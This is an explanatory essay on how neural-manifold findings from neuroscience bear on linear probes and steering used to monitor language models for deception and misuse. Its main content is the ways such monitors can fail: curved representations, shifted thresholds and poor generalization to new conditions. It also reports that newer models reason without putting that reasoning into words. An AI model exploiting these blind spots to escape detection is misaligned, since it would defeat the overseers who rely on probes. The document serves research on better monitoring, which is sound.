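# What neural manifold research implies for monitoring AI models with linear probes

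## Background: linear probes, steering and neural manifolds

A linear probe is a small classifier that detects a property of a language model's processing from the model's internal activity instead of its output. Developers use probes to monitor models for deception, misuse and other unwanted behaviour. They also use steering, which changes the internal activity while the model runs to change what it does. Both methods treat a concept as a straight direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Neuroscientists who record from large populations of neurons often find that the activity lies on a curved surface, which they call a neural manifold. If concepts in language models have curved shapes too, a straight direction may capture only part of them, and a monitor built on it may fail in ways that its developers' tests miss.

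These monitors matter more now because the main alternative is getting weaker. Developers typically oversee an AI agent with a second model, which reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. For example, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to inspect activity inside the model directly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind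 has deployed probes against misuse of its Gemini models, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as "Layer 0" of an internal system, beneath model-based reviewers, investigative agents and human responders. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

### How a probe works

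A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation x by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. All the points with the same score lie on a flat sheet perpendicular to the weight vector w, so the boundary between "concept present" and "concept absent" is flat wherever the developer puts the cut-off.

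A probe's weights come from labelled examples, so what it detects depends on how the developer builds those examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe on 306 true statements. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction that the assistant is honest and once after an instruction that it is deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each statement, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and trained only on the activations of the remaining words, which were identical in both versions. If they had included the instruction, the probe could have scored well by detecting the word "deceptive". More generally, a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes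 the usual check, a control task in which researchers give words random labels. If a probe does just as well on the random labels, its score is weak evidence about the concept.

There are two common ways to get the weights. The difference-of-means direction is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This requires no fitting. Logistic regression instead turns the score into a probability and adjusts the weights so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, with larger penalties for more confident errors.

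Difference of means and logistic regression can give quite different directions. Suppose that one entry of the activation equals the concept (0 or 1) plus some noise, and that a second entry contains only the same noise. The class averages differ only in the first entry, so the difference-of-means direction ignores the second. Logistic regression can learn to subtract the second entry from the first, which removes the noise and separates the classes perfectly. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the difference-of-means probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one only 64% of the time. This probability is called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and is the standard measure of a probe's performance. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

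A probe scores each token, but a monitor usually needs one verdict on the whole text. Developers therefore average the token scores, take the highest, use only the last token, or train the probe to weight some tokens more than others. This choice, called pooling, can matter as much as the probe's weights. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an audit from August 2026, tested a difference-of-means probe in 20 domains and reports a mean AUROC of 0.952 for the last token, 0.885 for the highest score and 0.853 for the average over all tokens. Averaging over the response alone gave 0.932, so most of the loss from averaging came from including the prompt. However, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which tested probes for detecting conversations with serious real-world consequences, found that averaging beat the last token.

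AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a monitor in use has to act on each input separately, so it needs a threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind's system can start a countermeasure instead of continuing to answer when the score passes the threshold. According to Bajwa and Poesio, thresholds are not comparable between the two kinds of probe, or between familiar and new data. A probe can therefore keep a high AUROC on new inputs while all its scores drift upwards, so that the old threshold flags harmless text. Judging a monitor therefore requires its false-alarm and miss rates at the threshold in use, measured on data unlike the training data.

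Probes are attractive because they need little extra compute. The model already computes its activations, so a probe adds only a weighted sum or something not much larger. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes, which were more elaborate than linear probes, detected cyber-misuse about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones.

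### Steering with the same direction

A developer steers a model by adding a multiple of a direction v to an activation x while the model runs, which changes x to x + αv. The later layers then use the changed activation. The direction can be the probe's weight vector. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that α = 1 moves the activation by the distance between the two class averages, measured along that direction, and then tried values of α from −2 to 2.

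Earlier studies, taken together, had suggested that logistic regression gives the better detector and difference of means the better steering vector. The example with two entries shows one way this could happen. The logistic-regression direction there raises the first entry and lowers the second, although the second has nothing to do with the concept. This helps cancel noise in a measurement, but steering along that direction changes more than the concept. Bajwa and Poesio ran both methods on one model and found the same pattern for deception and high-stakes awareness, but the reverse for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They trace the reversal partly to the data. The layer that steered best could also sit well before the layer that detected best. The study covers only one model and three behaviours, but that is enough to show that a direction that detects a concept well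 may not steer it well.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Probes and steering vectors both rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2025, up from 16 two years earlier, and found that a substantial share of them assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a model uses, but there are counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form, which covers only some concepts, is hard to refute but gives little help, because success with one concept in one model does not imply success with another concept or model.

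The word "linear" causes trouble of its own. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three meanings (a shared one-dimensional subspace, measurement with a probe, and intervention with a steering vector) and noted that nobody can say in advance how they relate. For monitoring it helps to split measurement in two, since telling whether a concept is present is easier than telling how much of it there is. That gives four claims:

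1. A flat boundary separates activations with the concept from activations without it.
2. A weighted sum of the activation's entries gives the concept's value, for example how high the stakes are and not merely whether they are high.
3. The concept occupies only one dimension, so that changing it and nothing else always moves the activation along the same line.
4. Moving an activation along the concept's direction changes the model's behaviour as intended, and leaves other things alone.

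A high AUROC on a yes-or-no test is evidence for only the first claim. Park and colleagues proved links between their three meanings, under stated conditions and with a suitable way of measuring angles between concepts. But Lee and colleagues stress that those proofs apply to the model's last layer, where it converts activations directly into probabilities for the next word. Kramár and colleagues, like many who build monitors, read a middle layer.

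Even the first claim depends on how the developer defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, which looks like evidence against a linear code. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone", where "my" refers to the player about to move, reached 99%. Because the players alternate, a black stone is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so the direction for "black" flips every turn and no single set of weights works for both players' turns.

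### Neural manifolds

Many animals have head-direction cells, neurons that each fire most at a preferred heading and less as the head turns away from it. One cell's firing rate is ambiguous, because equal turns to the left and right of its preferred heading lower the rate by the same amount. The combined firing of many cells with different preferred headings does identify the heading. Neuroscientists call this a population code.

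If we give each neuron an axis, as with the entries of an activation, the population's activity at any moment is a point. As the animal turns through a full circle, the point travels around a loop. This loop is a manifold, the smooth curve or surface that activity traces as the represented variable changes. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) reviews work that recovered such a loop from recordings of the mammalian head-direction system.

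There are two ways to count the ring's dimensions. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is one, the heading. Its linear dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain a stated share of the activity's variance. To see what that number is, suppose that a neuron with preferred heading φ fires at the rate a + b·cos(θ − φ) when the animal faces θ. This equals

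a + (b·cos φ)·cos θ + (b·sin φ)·sin θ

Every neuron's rate is therefore a mixture of cos θ and sin θ. If the preferred headings are evenly spread, the loop is a circle on a flat plane, and its linear dimension is two whether there are ten neurons or ten thousand.

If the neurons are more sharply tuned, the loop bends out of the plane. When each neuron's response is a narrower bump (an exponential of the cosine) that falls to half its height 34 degrees from the preferred heading, it takes four axes to contain 90% of the variance and six to contain 95%. The intrinsic dimension is still one. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds* makes the same distinction with a bowl, which extends through three dimensions although two coordinates locate any point on it. Principal component analysis, the usual tool for finding axes, finds the flat space that contains a curve but doesn't describe the curve itself.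 A concept reported to have "six dimensions" may therefore be a single variable represented along a curve.

The plain circle is enough to distinguish the four claims. Suppose the concept is "facing east rather than west", meaning anywhere in the eastern half of the compass. A flat boundary through the centre of the circle separates the two halves perfectly, so a probe would have an AUROC of 1. But no weighted sum gives the heading, because any such sum varies like a cosine. A probe pointed east therefore gives the same score to a heading 60 degrees north of east and one 60 degrees south of it. The code also needs two dimensions.

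Steering with the difference-of-means direction also goes wrong. The direction points due east, and its length is about 1.27 times the circle's radius. Adding it to the activation for due west gives a point close to the centre, where the activity barely indicates a heading. Adding it to the activation for due north gives a point well outside the circle, 1.62 radii from the centre. Both points are off-manifold, meaning that normal activity does not occur there, so there is no guarantee of how the rest of the network will respond.

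A concept that can be detected well may still lack a single consistent direction, either because its representation is curved or because it has a different direction in each context. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) examined how 46 image models represent the change from "two" to "three" in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within one kind of image, the direction was consistent in every case, but it carried over between kinds in only 47% of comparisons. Directions may carry over less well in images than in text, because a number can be written out in text, while a photograph of three fingers has almost nothing in common with a handwritten 3.

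The fourth claim can also fail because the model does not use the information the probe finds. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a probe that recovered the truth perfectly from a model's activations. When the probe's direction was added in small doses, up to 8.6% of the typical length of an activation, the rate of truthful answers did not rise or fall steadily as the dose increased. In one of the two models, the rate was zero before steering and stayed at zero over 1,000 trials at each dose. The probe's perfect accuracy was therefore no guide to how steering would work at these doses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposes a truth probe with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Removing the directions that best matched the probe changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as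 removing a set chosen using information on how active each direction was.

Steering along more directions helps somewhat. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), probes predicted which of three behavioural types an example of a model's written reasoning belonged to. Steering along any single direction flipped at most 5% of the examples of one type, while steering along a set of eight directions flipped 14 of 57, or about 25%. This is consistent with the concept having more than one dimension, but the sample is small and about three quarters of the examples did not flip even under strong steering.

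## What brain recordings show about the shape of population codes

The ring of head directions is the simplest curved code that neuroscientists have found in recordings. Other curved codes represent an animal's position, the evidence for a decision and the value of a reward. But the codes in some recordings, especially from motor areas, look flat.

### Rings and tori

Some of the clearest evidence for the ring comes from mice. Researchers recorded from the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus, a structure deep in the brain with many head-direction cells, while the mice foraged in an open arena. They counted each neuron's spikes in bins of about a tenth of a second, so each bin gave one point. The points formed a ring even in three mice with only 10, 22 and 37 recorded neurons.

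The researchers used persistent homology to confirm the shape without relying on a picture. This method places a ball around every point and grows the balls. As they merge, holes form between them and later fill in. Holes due to noise close quickly, while a hole that lasts over a wide range of ball sizes, such as the single hole in a ring, reflects the shape of the data.

The researchers then fitted a closed curve through the points and measured how far along it the activity was at each moment. This position closely matched the mouse's heading, although they hadn't used the heading to calculate it. In one mouse, position on the ring explained about 94% of the covariation between neurons, while the measured heading explained about 75%, possibly because position on the ring follows the mouse's own estimate of its heading, which can be wrong. Principal component analysis (PCA) often failed to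 reveal the ring because the ring twists through more than two axes.

The same ring appeared in REM sleep, when the mouse had no outside cues to its heading. When activity strayed from the ring, it tended to flow back. This would make the circuit hard to steer with an arbitrary vector, since the part of the vector pointing away from the ring would fade. In non-REM sleep the activity spread over a cone, with distance from the tip reflecting the population's overall activity. It made coherent sweeps about eight times as fast as its movements during waking. Decoders trained on waking data had detected little of this order because they treated the cone as if it were the ring. A readout that works well in one state can therefore miss much of what happens in another.

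Grid cells, in the medial entorhinal cortex, have a more complicated code. Each cell fires when the animal is at any of many places arranged in a hexagonal lattice. Because the lattice repeats, the population returns to the same state when the animal moves one lattice step in either of two independent directions. Describing the state therefore takes two circular coordinates, so the states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

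Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this torus in three rats, using probes that record from hundreds of neurons at once. They analysed six modules (groups of grid cells that work together) of 65 to 149 cells each. While the rats foraged, the activity of all six modules had the pattern of holes that a torus has, and these holes outlasted any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. The torus remained when the rats ran on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the lattice. It also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The module that showed no torus in either sleep stage had only 72 cells, which may have been too few to reveal one.

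Gardner and colleagues first reduced the data to six principal axes, which contained a particularly large share of the variance. Six makes sense because a hexagonal pattern is roughly the sum of three waves at 60 degrees to each other, and each wave needs a cosine axis and a sine axis. So the grid code has a linear dimension of about six, although its intrinsic dimension is two.

There is some dispute about where the torus comes from. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that rhythmic brain activity plays a key role in its appearance. The torus does not depend on the animal moving in two dimensions, since *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports one in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed.

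### Decisions and value

The representation of a circular variable has to curve, because a loop cannot become a straight line without a cut. Evidence and value run from low to high, so a brain could represent them along a straight line. They are also closer to what a monitor measures, such as how harmful a request is.

Okazawa, Hatch and colleagues (2021), in *Representational geometry of perceptual decisions in the monkey parietal cortex*, recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which is active when monkeys decide where to look. The monkeys looked at one of two targets to report which way a cloud of dots was moving, or to classify a morphed face as monkey or human, or as happy or sad. As the stimulus changed from strong evidence for one answer to strong evidence for the other, the population's activity moved along a curve. Three axes contained 78% of the variance in the motion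 task and 54% in the face task. Two areas of the prefrontal cortex had similar curves.

Weighted sums could read both the evidence and the difficulty of the stimulus from the curve. One sum tracked the evidence from one end of the curve to the other. Another separated easy stimuli from hard ones, because the ambiguous middle of the curve bulged away from the two ends, where the evidence was strong. But the monkeys don't seem to have used this difficulty signal. When they could choose a small, certain reward instead of answering, their choices depended on the evidence and had no detectable relation to the signal. As with the truth probes described earlier, information that a decoder can read may play no part in behaviour.

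The curve's orientation also changed with the task. The average firing rate of a population is a weighted sum with equal weights, so it works like a crude probe. For stimuli that favoured the neurons' preferred target, this average rose with the strength of the evidence in the motion task and fell in the face task. Okazawa and colleagues also compared 28 neurons across the two face tasks, in which the monkeys applied different rules to some of the same pictures. The best axis for reading the evidence differed by 19 degrees between the tasks, and a decoder built for one rule gave biased readings under the other.

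Okazawa and colleagues suggest that a curved code can be more precise than a straight one. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and high rates use more energy, so each neuron has a limited range of firing rates. A curve can fit a longer path into that range than a straight line can. For example, a half circle is 1.57 times as long as its diameter. Nearby values can therefore lie further apart, which improves precision if the readout can follow the curve. This explanation is plausible, but the recordings do not test it directly. The team also combined neurons from different sessions, which hides any noise that the neurons share, although small groups recorded together showed the same curve.

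In *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value* (2024), Jurewicz, Sleezer and colleagues linked a curve of this kind to bad decisions. They recorded 122 neurons from two macaques in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in weighing options. On each trial, a monkey faced four or seven hidden offers of juice. The monkey revealed an offer by looking at it, and could then accept it, move on or go back to an earlier one.

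Average firing across all neurons rose almost linearly with value, but the full pattern of activity did not change along a straight line. Its main axis contained 27% of the variance, compared with 38% in linearized control data, and further axes contained correspondingly more. A score that rises steadily with a variable is therefore poor evidence that the code is straight.

The team next trained a linear decoder on the upper half of the values and tested it on the lower half. The decoder should extrapolate if the code is straight, but the correlation between predicted and true values was −0.01. Training on the lower half and testing on the upper half also gave a correlation of about zero. A monitoring probe that ranks cases well within its training range may therefore be unable to rank cases outside it.

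If a brain region reads value from a curved code as a weighted sum, a terrible offer that a monkey would never accept should make the monkey choose worse among the others. The same weights have to suit every offer the monkey has seen, so the wider the range of values, the worse the weights fit and the harder it becomes to tell two good offers apart. Jurewicz and colleagues found that as the worst offer got lower, monkeys picked the best one less often and went back to look again more often. A leading theory, in which neurons scale their responses by the total value on offer, predicts the opposite.

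The evidence linking the curve to the mistakes is weaker than the evidence for the curve itself. Nobody changed the curvature to see whether the errors changed, and the task was not designed to test irrelevant offers. In trials where the monkeys never went back, the slope of the effect on accuracy fell from 0.17 to 0.05, with a confidence interval that reached zero.

The Transmitter's *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior* describes a related result in monkeys that learned to estimate time intervals. When the interval was more uncertain, activity in their frontal cortex followed a more curved path, which biased the activity towards the average interval. This curvature may be useful, since guessing near the average is sensible when the evidence is poor.

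### Why bell-shaped tuning produces strong curvature

These recordings each show a curve in one place. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, proved that strong curvature follows from a common way of encoding variables. In many brain areas, neurons are tuned like head-direction cells, each with its own preferred value. Suppose that the variable x runs around a circle of length 1, and that a neuron with preferred value α fires at the rate

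exp(−(x − α)² / 2σ²)

This is a bell curve, and σ is its width as a fraction of the whole circle. The proof then has four steps.

1. Take two neurons and average the product of their firing rates over all values of x. The result depends only on the distance δ between their preferred values, and is proportional to exp(−δ² / 4σ²).
2. Put these averages in a table with one row and one column per neuron, in order of preferred value. Since only distance matters, each row is a shifted copy of the row above. The principal axes of such a table are always sine and cosine waves across the neurons. The variance along each wave is the amount of that wave needed to build the bell curve from step 1, which is its Fourier transform.
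3. The Fourier transform of a bell curve is another bell curve, and the narrower the first, the wider the second. A wave that completes p cycles around the circle has variance proportional to exp(−4π²σ²p²).
4. Add up the variances, starting with the largest. Reaching 95% of the total takes about 0.44/σ axes.

For example, let σ be 0.1, which is 36 degrees on a compass. The constant pattern (p = 0) has a relative variance of 1. The two waves with one cycle have 0.674 each, the two with two cycles 0.206 each, and the two with three cycles 0.029 each, for a total of 2.82. The constant pattern and the one-cycle waves contain 83% of the total. Adding one two-cycle wave gives 91% and adding the other gives 98%, so it takes five axes to reach 95%. It takes nine if σ is 0.05 and 18 if σ is 0.025, although the intrinsic dimension is one in every case.

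The constant pattern is the average activity, so an analysis that subtracts the average first needs one fewer axis to contain the same patterns. When σ is 0.1, no single direction accounts for more than 37% of the remaining variance.

The number of axes grows much faster when neurons respond to a combination of variables. With D variables, each principal axis combines a wave in every variable, so there are many more waves to count. Most of the variance lies in waves whose combined frequency is around √D/σ, and the number of waves up to that frequency grows exponentially with D. For σ = 0.1, the numbers are:

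| Variables encoded (intrinsic dimension) | Axes needed for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 134 |
| 4 | about 700 |
| 5 | about 4,000 |
| 8 | more than 600,000 |

Five variables encoded this way would nearly fill the 4,096 dimensions of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The result does not depend on the exact bell shape. De and Chaudhuri show that any response limited to a small part of the range has a similar effect, because it takes many waves to build a narrow bump. They also prove exponential growth for neurons that multiply their responses to separate variables, even when each response is a smooth S-shaped curve over the whole range. The calculation assumes no noise, which would only add axes.

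The proof is a reason not to assume that one direction contains most of what a network represents about a variable. A flat boundary can still work when the linear dimension is high, and the extra axes can even help, since they give the boundary more ways to separate the points.

### The evidence for flat codes

In many recordings, population activity lies close to a flat subspace. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of how brains control movement, describes flat subspaces identified in motor and premotor cortex. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (2018) argues that motor cortex activity stays on much the same manifold across different movements.

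Straight axes also explain how an animal can prepare an arm movement without starting it too early, even though the same motor cortex neurons are active in both stages. Matthew Kaufman and colleagues gave this explanation in 2014, as The Transmitter recounts. During preparation, activity changes along axes perpendicular to the ones used in movement. A downstream area that takes a weighted sum along the movement axes therefore receives a steady signal until the movement starts.

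Learning can make a code easier to read with a flat boundary. In *Geometric reshaping of task-relevant representations in the primary visual cortex supports perceptual decisions*, Corbo, Caglar and colleagues (2026) trained mice to respond to one orientation and hold back for another, then compared neural activity in their primary visual cortex with that of untrained mice that only watched the same stimuli. In the trained mice, the responses to each orientation were more compact and had fewer dimensions from the start of the trial, and the two groups of responses then moved further apart. This increased manifold capacity, which measures how many categories a flat boundary can separate per available dimension. A trial's position along the line between the two groups also predicted how likely the mouse was to respond.

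An earlier abstract from the same team, *The geometry of primary visual cortex representations is dynamically adapted to task performance* (Caglar, Corbo and colleagues, 2025), compared 10 trained mice with 7 untrained ones. Mice with higher manifold capacity performed better. The number of dimensions did not explain which mice did better at a given difficulty, so it is a poor substitute for measuring separability directly.

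These results are compatible with curvature. Orientation is a circular variable, and a flat boundary can still separate two categories on a ring, as in the earlier example of east and west.

The motor recordings are harder to reconcile with strong curvature, and there are three reasons why they might look flatter than the underlying code.

**Simple tasks.** A short piece of a curve is almost straight, so if an experiment covers only 60 degrees of a circle, one axis contains 98% of the variance. For a half circle, one axis still contains 84%. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of simple, instructed tasks tend to find about ten dimensions or fewer, while studies with complex stimuli or looser tasks often find many more. Its analysis of mouse responses to 2,800 natural images supports a high dimension.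 In artificial networks trained on 20 simple tasks, it found a low dimension that followed from the structure of the tasks. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations in parietal cortex* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) suggests that the low-dimensional code in LIP might be special to tasks in which the animal reports its choice with a single action.

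An analysis cannot find more axes than there are recorded neurons. In simulations by De and Chaudhuri, the measured linear dimension rose as they added neurons, then levelled off at its true value. A few dozen cells were enough to reveal the head-direction ring, but revealing the torus required far larger recordings. This problem largely disappears in a language model, where researchers can read every entry of every activation.

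Nearly all studies of low-dimensional activity during behaviour have used linear methods, which return a flat space whatever the shape of the data. Studies of motor cortex commonly keep enough principal components to explain a chosen share of the variance. *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* (2021) found this to be the least accurate of the methods it tested. Parallel analysis, which keeps only the components that explain more variance than expected from shuffled data, was much more accurate and handled mild curvature.

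The choice of tool cannot explain all of the flatness, though. PCA with a strict cut-off overestimates the number of dimensions in a strongly curved code. So if a study records many neurons during varied behaviour and finds that a few axes contain 95% of the variance, the code is close to flat. A plot of the top three axes is much weaker evidence of flatness when they contain only half of the variance.

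Some of the flatness in motor cortex is therefore probably real. De and Chaudhuri suggest that motor cortex may work mainly by generating patterns that unfold over time, and that such a system may need to stay in a few flat dimensions to remain smooth and controllable. They add that areas whose codes generalize to new situations may also have a low linear dimension. On this view, how much a code curves depends on what the network uses it for.

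### Predictions for other networks

The safest prediction is that circular variables, such as angles, times of day and days of the week, will form loops in a network's activations. A loop must form if the network gives similar values similar activations and different values different ones, and it needs at least two axes. This follows from the mathematics and does not depend on anything specific to brains.

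Quantities that run from low to high, such as the stakes of a conversation or a model's confidence, should often follow an arc. This prediction is less certain, because only some of the reasons for curvature in the brain apply to language models. Unlike firing rates, the entries of an activation can be negative, and large ones use no extra energy. But many models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it, which limits the range. They also still have to tell nearby values apart. Over a narrow range the arc would look straight, so a test set of only moderately risky conversations would not reveal it.

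The number of axes should depend on how selective the network's units are. If each unit responds to a small part of a variable's range, or multiplies its responses to several variables, the code should spread over many axes. A few axes may be enough if most units respond steadily across the whole range and add their responses to several variables.

Flat boundaries should work best for categories that the network has learned to treat differently. Refusal is a natural candidate, because developers train models to answer some requests and decline others. The mouse results give less reason to expect a clean boundary for a property that training never required the model to distinguish, since the untrained mice saw the same stimuli as the trained ones but their neural responses were harder to separate.

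The best direction for a probe may change with the task even if the concept stays the same. A turn of 19 degrees, as in LIP, would by itself reduce the signal along the old direction by only about 5%, but the LIP decoder's readings were still substantially biased. A probe with a similar bias could still rank inputs well within each task but have the wrong threshold when the task changes.

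## When a flat boundary can read a curved code

A linear probe draws a flat boundary, which can separate two groups of points on a curved surface whenever their convex hulls do not overlap. A group's convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) use this condition for separability in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* to treat curved surfaces as solid shapes. The hulls of the eastern and western headings on the earlier circle do not overlap, so a probe can separate them perfectly. No flat boundary can separate two groups if one surrounds the other, as a ring surrounds its centre.

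How many yes-or-no questions a probe can answer about a curved code therefore depends on how many axes the curve extends along.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a language model places the seven days of the week at equal steps around a circle. A straight line across the circle always cuts off an unbroken run of days, so it can separate the weekend from the working week but not Tuesday and Thursday from the other five days. A run can be one to six days long and can start on any day, which gives 42 ways to label the days "yes" or "no". Labelling every day "yes" or every day "no" brings the total to 44, out of 2⁷ = 128 possible labellings.

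A formula due to Thomas Cover, which Chung and colleagues use as their starting point, gives the same number. It counts the labellings of P points that a flat boundary through the origin can produce in N dimensions:

L(P, N) = 2 · [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)]

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. A probe has a threshold, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. The threshold counts as one extra dimension, so for a circle in a plane N is 3, and L(7, 3) = 2 · (1 + 6 + 15) = 44. The formula applies when the points are in general position, which means, for example, that no three lie on one line. Points on a circle meet this condition.

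The formula comes from adding one point at a time. Each of the L(P, N) labellings of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way, and in both ways if the boundary can pass through the new point while keeping the old points on their correct sides. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so L(P, N−1) labellings extend in both ways. Therefore L(P+1, N) = L(P, N) + L(P, N−1).

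When sharper tuning bends the loop out of the plane, the first two extra axes carry the second harmonic, which completes two cycles per week. A weighted sum of the first two harmonics can change sign four times around the loop, so the "yes" days can form two separate runs. N is now 5, and a flat boundary can produce 114 labellings, including Tuesday and Thursday against the rest. The other 14 alternate as often as seven days allow, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday against the other four. A third harmonic brings the number of axes to six, and a flat boundary can then produce all 128 labellings.

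| Shape of the code | Axes | Labellings available, of 128 | Six-day labellings that settle the seventh day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 14 | 10 of 12 |
| Circle | 2 | 44 | 20 of 32 |
| Loop with two harmonics | 4 | 114 | 10 of 62 |
| Loop with three harmonics | 6 | 128 | 0 of 64 |

If a quantity that runs from low to high, such as risk, is coded along a straight line, a flat boundary can only separate everything above some level from everything below it. If the line bends into an arc, the boundary can also pick out a middle range. For example, seven levels of risk could be numbered from −3 to 3, each with a second coordinate equal to its square. The middle three levels would have squares of 0 or 1 and the others 4 or 9, so a cut at 2.5 on the second axis would isolate the middle three. The difficulty signal that Okazawa and colleagues found works the same way.

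The extra labellings tend to tolerate less noise, which Cover's formula doesn't include. A smaller gap between the two sides leaves less room for noise. On the circle, the gap is 0.85 for a run of three days, 0.68 for the weekend and 0.38 for a single day. With the bell-shaped tuning described earlier and σ = 0.1, the third harmonic has only a fifth of the amplitude of the first. The gap between Monday, Wednesday and Friday and the other days is then only 0.32, even with all six axes.

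With extra axes, the training labels also constrain the probe's answers on new cases less. The last column of the table shows this for a probe trained on six days and tested on the seventh. Suppose Tuesday and Thursday are "yes", Friday to Monday are "no", and Wednesday has no label. On the circle, Wednesday has to be "yes", because the "yes" days must be consecutive. With two harmonics, it can be either. With three, the unlabelled day can be either however the other six are labelled. Even then, training methods that favour small weights will often extend the labels smoothly, since weak harmonics need large weights.

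The same arithmetic applies to whole activations. Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples in general position, and half of all possible labellings of 8,194 such examples. Perfect accuracy on a training set of a few thousand examples is therefore no evidence that the model represents the concept.

### Combinations of variables

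Some oversight concepts combine simpler ones. A lie, for instance, is a mismatch between what a speaker says and what the speaker believes. Let s be +1 if a model's output states that a claim is true and −1 if it states that the claim is false, and let b be +1 if the model internally represents the claim as true and −1 if it does not. If every entry of the activation is a weighted sum of s and b, the four possible cases form the corners of a parallelogram. The two mismatched cases sit at opposite corners, so the line segment between them crosses the segment between the two matched cases. A flat boundary therefore cannot separate mismatches from matches, though it can produce the other 14 of the 16 possible labellings of the corners.

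If some entries also respond to the product s·b, the mismatch becomes readable. In neuroscience, a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several variables at once. The mixing is linear if the variables' effects add and nonlinear if the effect of one variable depends on another, and only nonlinear mixing adds dimensions. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) describes prefrontal neurons tuned to mixtures of several aspects of a task. A population of such neurons can supply simple readouts with many different combinations of those aspects.

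A network may mix variables even when it doesn't need the combination, though. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixing also makes the representation more reliable and efficient, whatever the task and whether or not the readout is linear.

### Generalizing to new conditions

A probe for lies has to work on topics and in situations missing from its training data. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) developed a test for this in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. Two monkeys learned which of four pictures meant they should release a button and which would earn them a drink. The rules switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials, so the monkeys had to keep track of which of two contexts they were in. Four pictures in two contexts give eight conditions. The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts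 of the prefrontal cortex.

To measure how well a decoder generalizes across conditions:

1. Choose a variable, such as context, that splits the conditions into two groups.
2. Set aside some conditions from each group.
3. Train a linear decoder for the variable on the remaining conditions.
4. Test it on the conditions set aside.
5. Repeat for every way of choosing the conditions, and average the accuracies.

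The result is the cross-condition generalization performance. An ordinary held-out test is easier because it uses new trials from the training conditions.

Ordinary decoding can succeed when cross-condition generalization fails completely. In the second after a picture appeared, an ordinary decoder read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalization was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex just before the picture appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 90%, but cross-condition generalization was about 80%, a difference between the two codes that the ordinary test alone would not have shown.

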